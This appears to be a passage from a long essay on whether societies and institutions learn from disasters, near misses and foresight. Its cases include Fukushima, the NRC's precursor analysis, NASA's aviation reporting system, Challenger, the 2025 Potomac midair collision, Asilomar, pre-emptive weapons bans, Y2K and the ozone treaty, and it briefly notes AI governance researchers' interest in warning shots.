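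In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use Fukushima, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island to argue that such catastrophes are seldom unforeseeable, and that people knew about the hazards but failed to act for organisational, political and economic reasons. After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find someone who gave a warning, but they rarely count the warnings that came to nothing. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of negligence, partly because it doubted that the forecast behind the company's 2008 tsunami estimate was reliable enough to oblige them to stop the reactors. That seems a reasonable answer to whether they had to shut the plant, but a poor excuse for leaving backup generators and switchgear in basements that a large wave would flood. Moving some of them uphill would have been cheap by comparison. TEPCO had enough information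 in 2008, but no rule required it to act on an uncertain estimate and its regulator was not willing to insist.

### Why some disasters open a window

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem that needs attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop and discard proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. When the three meet, a policy window opens, a short period in which the rules can change. Kingdon thought that bringing the streams together usually takes policy entrepreneurs, people who already have a proposal and attach it to the current problem.

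The drug laws fit his account closely. The 1938 bill had been pending for five years, and FDA officials had campaigned for it by exhibiting harmful and fraudulent products that were legal under the old law. The elixir deaths then provided a problem that nobody could dispute. Kefauver similarly tied his fading bill to thalidomide in 1962. The drug provisions of 1938 fit less well, because the deaths led Congress to change them as well as pass them.

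Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the disasters themselves in *After Disaster* (1997). He calls them focusing events, which are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, are concentrated in one place or community, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. One of his cases is the 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which broke a deadlock of more than a decade in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

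Birkland found that the effect of an event depends heavily on who is ready to use it. In the United States, an organised community of scientists and engineers used earthquakes to press for better building standards. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so Congress talked mostly about relief after them. He later stressed in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) that attention is different from learning, because a government can hold hearings and pass a law that doesn't address what went wrong.

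### Five conditions for international action

Researchers on AI governance have recently gone back to these cases because many of them expect governments to come together after a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a greater future danger plain. A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests that international agreements follow when a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the major governments' interests are aligned, and a workable solution is ready. The treaty that protected the ozone layer met all five conditions.

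COVID-19 killed millions but led to only limited changes in the rules. After severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002–03, governments strengthened the international rules on reporting outbreaks. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 produced many calls for better preparation but no new treaty. COVID-19 did lead to a treaty, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. However, it has no means of enforcement, the United States stayed out, and members postponed the rules on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. Congress also provided only a small part of the roughly $65 billion that the White House proposed spending in 2021 to prepare for future pandemics.

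The table applies the five conditions to the main cases in this section. The entries are judgements, and several could reasonably be reversed.

| Disaster | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Ready solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | National law within a year |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | At home | Partly | INPO and national reforms, no treaty |
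| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Yes, onshore | Yes | No | At home | Yes | National safety cases from 1993 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Slight | At home | Partly | Non-binding plan, strong national reforms |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Weak treaty after five years |

Of the factors listed, having a solution ready has the best support, since a draft or working model already existed before every disaster that quickly produced a strong rule. Cross-border harm seems to matter only for treaties, and it is not enough to produce a good one. COVID-19 reached almost every country, but disagreement over its origin, in particular whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, made cooperation between the United States and China harder. Fukushima suggests that existing rules, which the list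 leaves out, also matter. The conventions on notification and assistance were already in place, which left less for a new treaty to do, so the weak response may partly reflect earlier success.

Aligned politics is the least useful condition for prediction. Few people would have expected the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, to champion a strong ozone treaty. Observers mostly infer alignment from the agreement that followed, which makes the condition nearly circular.

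The sample is also very small. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so four famous cases cannot show which conditions are necessary. Researchers chose these cases because people already talked about them, so events that governments ignored and the public forgot are missing. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and notes the same difficulty. Some of the researchers point out that they have only one history to work from and cannot see what would have happened otherwise.

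Hatz's review also contains a case that counts against relying on windows. The atomic bomb made radical proposals respectable for a few years after 1944, including a plan for an international body to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. Everyone understood the problem and a detailed solution existed, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. The five conditions are a sensible checklist for what to build in advance, but they can't be used to forecast how governments will respond to a particular disaster.

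### Did experience or assessed preparedness help against COVID-19?

The pandemic allows a rough test of reactive against anticipatory competence, because experts had graded countries' preparedness just before it began. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on factors such as laboratories, emergency plans and health systems. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. Some other countries had recent experience of SARS or Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a related disease that caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015.

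The death rates below are approximate and come from dividing official deaths by population.

| Country | Rank in 2019 | Major SARS or MERS outbreak | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | No | 105 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | No | 110 |
| Canada | 5 | SARS | 40 |
| South Korea | 9 | MERS | 2 |
| Singapore | 24 | SARS | 0.5 |
| New Zealand | 35 | No | 0.5 |
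| Vietnam | 50 | SARS | Under 0.1 |

South Korea shows how experience could help. MERS infected 186 people there and killed 38, and the public blamed the government for slow testing and secrecy. Parliament then allowed regulators to approve new tests quickly in an emergency and gave investigators wider powers to trace contacts. The country found its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020, about when the United States did. Within about two weeks its regulator had approved a commercial test, while American laboratories had faulty kits from their government and could not test widely until March.

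Ru, Yang and Zou (2021) found in *Management Science* that people in countries with SARS deaths in 2003 searched for information about the new virus earlier, and that their governments imposed social distancing faster. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found in *PLOS ONE* that the preparedness index did not predict how well rich countries responded. A much larger study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

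Defenders of the index reply that these comparisons rest on poor data. Countries with low scores tend to be poorer, to have younger populations and to miss many deaths in their records, so their results look better than they were. In *BMJ Global Health* (2023), Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores did have lower mortality. The United States remained a striking exception. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, which gives them a stake in the result, but any fair test would have to make these corrections.

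The case for experience also has weaknesses. Only a handful of places had large SARS or MERS outbreaks, and most are in East and Southeast Asia, so their results may also reflect a habit of wearing masks or governments that could enforce quarantine. New Zealand did as well as Singapore without such an outbreak, helped by its isolation and early border closure. The advantage could also wear off. Hong Kong lost 299 people to SARS and kept COVID-19 deaths very low for two years, but when Omicron arrived in early 2022, many old people were unvaccinated, and the city's death rate became one of the highest in the world.

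Experience was probably the better predictor of the speed of the response in early 2020, but neither predictor was clearly better for deaths over the whole pandemic. Where experience helped, it seems to have done so through laws, stockpiles and agencies that had to be maintained afterwards. Canada had the worst SARS outbreak outside Asia, with 44 deaths. The province of Ontario then bought about 55 million protective masks, but they had expired by the time COVID-19 arrived.

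## Can institutions learn from near misses instead of disasters?

Countries gained their experience of SARS and MERS through deaths. A near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did not, offers experience with much less harm. Near misses usually outnumber disasters, and they leave witnesses who can explain what they were thinking. But people have to notice a near miss, tell someone, judge how serious it was and then change something, and institutions have failed at each step.

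The United States built its national aviation reporting system after a warning stayed inside one company. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington at night descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots realised this only after landing. They told their airline's new reporting programme, which warned other United pilots, but no channel existed for warning anyone else. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *ASRS* traces the idea of a national system to this crash.

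### Reporting to someone who cannot punish

The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975, but pilots who admitted a mistake would be confessing to the body that could fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and anyone else in aviation can send NASA an account of what went wrong. The reporter's name goes on a detachable strip, which NASA's staff can use to get in touch with questions before they stamp it and send it back without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else in the report that might identify the people involved. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) bars the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except for reports of crimes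 and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

The returned strip also gives the reporter limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the incident from another source and finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspension as long as the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or sign of incompetence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent NASA the report within ten days, which the stamped strip proves. This gives pilots a selfish reason to write down their mistakes while they still remember them, which is probably a more dependable motive than public spirit.

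By about 2002, NASA had received more than 558,000 reports and issued roughly 4,000 alerts about problems such as confusing charts and faulty equipment. It also mailed a monthly bulletin of lessons to more than 80,000 people, partly because those who file reports tend to stop if they never hear back.

Because reporting is voluntary, the system is much better at explaining why mistakes happen than at counting them. NASA warns that the reports are not a representative sample. If reports of a certain mistake double, pilots may be making it more often, or they may just be more willing to admit it. NASA also cannot make anyone act on what it learns. Many airlines now run similar programmes for their own staff, with the FAA's agreement, and these collect details that a national system might miss. But NASA points out that a company may be tempted to suppress embarrassing findings, and unless it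 shares its data, other airlines are no better off than TWA was in 1974.

### Calculating how close a reactor came

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, tries to measure how serious their near misses are. It concentrates on precursors, which are near misses that form an identifiable step in a known path to disaster, so analysts can estimate how close each one came.

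An expert committee recommended this kind of analysis in September 1978, six months before Three Mile Island. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer after the accident and published the first major report, which reviewed events from 1969 to 1979, in 1982.

The analysts treat whatever failed as certain, because it happened. They then ask which other barriers would also have had to fail before the reactor's core was damaged, and multiply the probabilities of those failures:

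P(core damage, given the event) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling and two independent barriers remain, a backup pump that fails 2% of the time and an emergency procedure that fails 5% of the time. The conditional probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The crew may have regained control without much trouble, but about one in 1,000 such events would damage the core.

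When equipment is broken for a while but nothing happens that would require it, analysts also need the probability that something would have happened in that time. Say a backup generator was out of order for a month at a plant that loses outside power once in 25 years on average. The chance of losing outside power in that month was about 1 in 300. If the same two barriers would have remained, the probability of core damage was about 1 in 300,000. The NRC counts only the increase over the plant's normal risk, which here would be slightly smaller.

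The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets these thresholds:

| Probability of core damage | Classification |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

For events that shut a reactor down, the NRC uses a higher minimum at some plants so that routine shutdowns do not count as precursors. The two-barrier example above is exactly at the threshold for a significant precursor. The NRC aims for zero significant precursors a year, and its list as of July 2024 had none after February 2002.

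Specialists at the Idaho National Laboratory review 100 to 200 reports from nuclear plant operators in a typical year and screen out about 85% of them. For the most serious of the rest, analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjust a computer model of the plant to match the event, and consider whether the crew could have repaired the fault or found another way to cool the reactor. A second analyst checks the result, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any event classed as a precursor. The analysts also look for faults that overlapped. For example, a generator that fails its monthly test may have been broken since the previous test, and the plant's other generator may have been out of service for maintenance during five of those days.

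This method requires analysts to know the path from the event to the disaster, the failure rates of the barriers along it, and how those barriers depend on each other. If the pump and the emergency procedure in the example both need the same electrical panel, and that panel fails 1% of the time, the probability of core damage rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90. The models can also omit paths to disaster. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks from other evidence. Not all of the models included earthquake risks until December 2017, more than six years after Fukushima.

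Kroll and colleagues criticise risk estimates of this general kind because organisations often multiply probabilities they have only assumed to be low, sometimes on the manufacturer's word, and forget that maintenance may be poor. The criticism applies less to precursor analysis than to estimates made entirely on paper, because each of its calculations starts from a failure that occurred. If events keep occurring on paths that the models rate as negligible, analysts have reason to doubt the models. But the probabilities for the remaining barriers are still estimates, and an industry without a long operating record would have to guess them.

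### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A misleading gauge reading led the operators to think the system had plenty of water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and closed another valve to stop the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no damage. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island misread the same signs while their reactor was at nearly full power, and took more than two hours to stop the leak.

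Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. In February 1978 one of its senior engineers urged the company to give operators clear instructions about when not to shut off the emergency pumps. According to the presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island, the company sent no such instructions in the thirteen months before the accident. The engineer had already done the difficult part by recognizing that the operators' natural reaction to a sticking valve was more dangerous than the valve itself. But no one in the industry had a duty to get his warning to the people who ran other plants.

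Davis-Besse had another serious near miss in June 1985. The reactor lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, an operator mistakenly cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve again failed to close properly. This time the crew closed the valve behind it and restored the emergency water by hand. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 1 in 100, the highest figure for any event on its list since then. The crew's response suggests that the industry had learned how to handle a stuck valve, but this did not help with slow corrosion that nobody was looking at. In 2002 inspectors found that leaking coolant had badly corroded the lid of the same reactor, and the NRC put the probability of core damage from that and other faults at 6 in 1,000.

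### Challenger and the acceptable damage

People who see a near miss repeatedly can also come to regard it as normal. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had been finding scorched or eroded rings in boosters from earlier flights since 1981, although the design allowed for no erosion. The shuttle had returned safely each time, and the engineers studied the damage, explained it and concluded that enough of the ring had survived to justify the next flight.

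The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, NASA's engineers and managers mostly followed their procedures for reviewing risks, and through those procedures they gradually increased the amount of damage they counted as acceptable. A check for rule-breaking would therefore have found very little, although people often use her phrase to mean that workers got into the habit of breaking rules.

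The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because the forecast was much colder than for any previous launch. Managers were not convinced, since the boosters' O-rings had been damaged on warm days as well as cold ones. The presidential commission on the accident later pointed out that this comparison covered only flights with damage. All four launches at joint temperatures below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer launches. The connection with cold is hard to miss once flights without damage are included, but an office that collects reports only when something goes wrong will have no records of those flights.

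### The helicopter route at Washington National

Before the Potomac collision of January 2025, several organisations had recorded years of near misses in some detail. Helicopter Route 4 ran along the east bank of the Potomac River, under the landing path to Runway 33 at Washington National Airport. A helicopter over the shoreline at the maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach, and the gap shrank if the helicopter strayed towards the middle of the river. On the night of 29 January an Army Black Hawk helicopter was over the river at about 278 feet when it collided with a regional jet.

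Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, set out the NTSB's analysis for Congress as the board's chairwoman. Investigators found signs of the danger in several sets of data:

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | Close calls with helicopters near the airport, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Collision-avoidance systems | Commands to pilots to move out of another aircraft's way, April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
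| Automated FAA monitoring | Helicopters and airplanes within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet of height, October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 a month |
| Radar tracks | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airplane, January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |

At 390 a month, there were about 15,200 encounters over 39 months, in line with the 15,000 that The Air Current and others reported. Most were probably not dangerous, because aircraft often pass within a mile of each other near a busy airport and many crews could see one another. The 348 encounters within 500 feet are harder to excuse. Pilots filed fewer than two reports a month, which suggests that a voluntary reporting system can miss many encounters.

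The FAA had the data but did not use them to look for this danger. Its automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, and two aircraft can come very close without breaking one. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", so it could not easily compare airports. At the NTSB's hearing, FAA officials acknowledged that they had missed the warning signs.

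Many airports produce worrying numbers, but the FAA also had advice from people who knew exactly where the problem was at this one. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers from the airport tower proposed moving or abolishing that part of Route 4, and they repeated the proposal in later years. Members remembered getting little explanation of why senior managers had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision hotspots on the helicopter charts. The agency refused, saying hotspots were for movements on the ground.

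Some people who could have acted on near misses never heard about them. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system reacts to a helicopter that lacks one, the helicopter's crew may never find out. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its helicopters had been setting off these alarms. The Army had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data, and its brigade safety manager said nobody had filed a near-miss report about a close encounter between aircraft.

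Homendy cites Vaughan to explain what happened in the tower and the cockpits. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and avoid them, which kept traffic moving. Pilots were supposed to spot an aircraft before asking permission to avoid it by sight, but an Army instructor admitted that he sometimes said he had the traffic in sight before he did, if he knew it was far away. The practice worked for years, so controllers stopped expecting it to fail. They were also used to false alarms. A conflict alert could be heard behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the crash, and an earlier study had estimated that 81–87% of such alerts were a nuisance.

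The probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins with the FAA's placement of the helicopter route and its failure to review the routes and the data or act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The board also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to tell pilots about errors in their altimeters. It recommended a public database of objectively defined close encounters and a process for promptly telling everyone involved in one.

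The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the crash and roughly twelve years after controllers first suggested it. Even so, on 1 May another Black Hawk and an airliner came within 0.4 miles and 200 feet of each other near the airport, according to Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*.

### Why a narrow escape can be reassuring

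In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked people, including NASA staff, to rate the fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had made several poor decisions, such as skipping a review to save time. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings. Either the mission went smoothly, the spacecraft survived a fault only because the sun happened to be in a helpful position, or the fault ended the mission. People who read about the near miss judged the manager about as kindly as those who read about the smooth mission, and much more kindly than those who read about the failure.

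In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a dust storm that might wreck it or stop and wait. Those who learned that the rover had already come through storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. The researchers had given everyone the same probability of damage, so the earlier escapes were no reason to think the next storm safer. The participants seem to have worried less about the same odds, without recalculating them.

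Outside a laboratory, people aren't told the true probability of a disaster, so a run of escapes is some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that each storm has a 40% or a 5% chance of wrecking the rover. After three storms without damage, the driver should be about 80% confident in the lower figure. Feeling safer after an escape can therefore be reasonable. The mistake is to notice only that the disaster did not happen and overlook what the event revealed about the protection. A scorched O-ring on a shuttle that landed safely still showed that the seal was not working as its designers intended.

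The description of a near miss can change which of these facts people notice. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, asked people how they would prepare for a hurricane. Those who read that their home had come through earlier storms undamaged were less inclined to protect themselves. People were more inclined to do so if the account added that a storm had brought a tree down on a neighbour's car. Readers of an accident report may therefore become less careful if they read "no injuries, no damage" and more careful if they read "one more failure would have melted the core". The NRC's probabilities similarly show how much protection was left.

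The experiments used imaginary decisions with little at stake, but some evidence comes from real airlines. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied US carriers from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after incidents that gave no clear sign of serious danger. Accidents were rare in those years, so the difference between the two kinds of incident may be less sharp than the results suggest.

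## Have societies ever acted before a technology did harm?

In a few cases, people have restricted or repaired a technology before it injured anyone, relying on theory or on its likeness to something they already feared rather than on an accident or near miss. These cases are the best available evidence of what anticipatory competence can do. Few of them were completely unprompted, and in several it is still unclear whether the danger was real.

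### Gene splicing and the Asilomar conference

The pause in recombinant DNA research grew out of doubts about one experiment. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another virus researcher, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

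About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA experiments could restart. Nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were, so the participants ranked them by guesswork and proposed stricter precautions for those that worried them more. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it paid for.

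The pause lasted about seven months, but the rules delayed some researchers for longer. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. A rival team working with the company Genentech built its insulin genes from chemicals, which the rules did not cover, and finished first. NIH began relaxing the rules soon afterwards, as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

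Biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments without an accident to prompt them, but they did have a recent scare in mind. The virus SV40 had contaminated polio vaccines given to tens of millions of people between 1955 and 1963, apparently without harming them. Restraint was also unusually easy because few laboratories could do the work and many depended on the same funder. Participants at the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda, and in those same years the Soviet Union was secretly starting a weapons programme that would use the new techniques.

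### Bans on weapons that nobody had used

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. No country had put a nuclear weapon in orbit by then, but a test had shown some of the damage one could do there. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion put out street lights in Hawaii and left a belt of radiation that disabled several satellites.

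The two superpowers gave up little when they agreed in the Outer Space Treaty not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and it is harder to control and maintain than a missile in a silo. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list the ban among the successful pre-emptive ones and argue that restraint was easier in the Cold War because mainly two governments had to agree. Countries can ask to watch each other's launches and visit each other's facilities on the Moon, but the treaty gives nobody the right to inspect a satellite. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban. The treaty has held for more than half a century, but mostly while neither side wanted the weapon very much.

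The campaign to ban blinding lasers took longer. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution against lasers designed to blind soldiers, and the International Committee of the Red Cross took up the cause. Many governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Campaigners had no victims to point to, so they compared the lasers to the poison gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. They also argued that doctors could not treat the injury and that even countries with the death penalty no longer blinded criminals. Early in 1995 companies advertised two such weapons for sale, which made the threat harder to dismiss. The US Department of Defense dropped its opposition and cancelled its research programme, and governments adopted the ban that October.

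The protocol covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and sets no limit on a laser's power. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes an excerpt from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, which argues that successful pre-emptive bans usually target intent in this way because nobody can predict how a technology will develop. This leaves a large gap, since armies may still use lasers to aim weapons or measure distances, even if those lasers accidentally blind soldiers. Lamberth and Scharre still count the ban as a success so far.

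An earlier ban on bombing from the air failed. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons. They limited the ban to five years because they expected somebody to invent a more accurate airship. Britain refused to ratify it. By the second conference, in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed a renewal. Britain now supported one because it feared air power would threaten its navy. Too few powers ratified the renewal for it to matter. An Italian pilot bombed Ottoman positions in Libya in November 1911, and by 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

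In 1899, governments correctly identified the danger and banned bombing from the air before any aeroplane had flown, but the ban lasted only as long as such bombing was useless. A replacement rule in 1907 prohibited attacks on "undefended" towns. Lamberth and Scharre think it failed partly because its drafters did not foresee how poorly any town could defend itself against bombers.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, add that an arms control rule must be simple and that armies must be able to keep it. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany tried to spare each other's cities until German crews bombed central London by mistake in August 1940. A ban on gas is harder to break by accident than a rule against hitting civilians, which a pilot can break by flying off course.

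Some scholars of the laws of war argue that a failed ban can still be useful, because later negotiators build on it. The 1868 ban on explosive bullets led fairly directly to the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which Britain had insisted were legal. The argument is reasonable for bullets but much weaker for bombing, since governments did not agree on detailed rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977.

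### The year 2000 and asteroids

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many machines would read 2000 as 1900. This danger was unusually easy to foresee because people knew the date of the failure in advance and engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward. Some faults appeared early, such as shop terminals rejecting credit cards that expired in 2000. By the usual estimates, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, about $100 billion of it in the United States.

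Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A computer system that processed American spy satellite images failed for several days. A faulty program at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and staff wrongly told 154 of them they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax, a reaction often called the preparedness paradox.

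The Australian economist John Quiggin made a more careful version of this criticism in 2005. He argued that countries and small firms that had done little to prepare fared about as well as those that had spent heavily, so most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who had worked on the problem, disagreed. He said engineers had found and corrected a great many serious faults beforehand.

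The international comparison is weaker than it looks because countries that started late, such as Italy, relied less on computers and used software that American companies had already repaired. The small firms are harder to explain this way, since many of them were in countries where everybody else had prepared. Spending on banks, payrolls and power companies was probably worthwhile, but much of the spending on checking lifts and office equipment probably was not. Waiting for an office printer to fail is sensible because its failure won't kill anyone.

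Asteroids are not a technology, but the search for them is an unusually clear example of anticipation, because there is hardly any credible record of an asteroid killing anybody. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. In 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. Four years later NASA set a goal of finding 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. It met the goal slightly late, spending a few million dollars a year.

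Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can calculate where it will go. If asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, the chance of an impact in any given century is about 1 in 5,000. Astronomers have found more than 90% of them, and none of those is on course to hit us in the next hundred years, so the remaining risk for that period is under 1 in 50,000. A cheap survey was enough to rule out most of the danger.

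The next step in the search for dangerous asteroids has gone more slowly. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided little money, and astronomers had found fewer than half of them by 2025. NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into a small one in 2022, which shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour.

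### Did foresight or the ozone hole save the ozone layer?

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage living cells. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and non-toxic, and companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and hundreds of other products. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that this stability made CFCs a threat to ozone. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then loses that atom in a second reaction and can destroy another ozone molecule.

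Companies and consumers reacted before governments did. In 1975 SC Johnson removed CFCs from its aerosols worldwide because of what its chief executive called a hypothesis. By the company's own account, an industry executive urged it to wait for a longer study. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that emissions from American aerosols fell about 41% before the ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The agency expected many shoppers to notice no difference.

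CFCs were relatively easy to replace in spray cans, because manufacturers could use other gases or a pump. Spray cans accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, according to Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*. Canada and a few Nordic countries also acted against CFC spray cans, but most of the world did not, and growth in other uses of CFCs cancelled out the gains.

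In March 1985 twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research but did not require cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments also agreed to resume talks on a binding protocol and aim to finish within two years. On 16 May, eight weeks later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone above their station at Halley Bay was falling steeply every southern spring, to levels about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and people still disagree about whether it resulted from foresight or from the discovery of the ozone hole.

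Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, credits foresight for the treaty. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told the Senate that most scientists at the time regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had found no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and models predicted no worldwide loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions. He called the treaty "preventive action on a global scale" that imposed real costs to avoid a theoretical danger.

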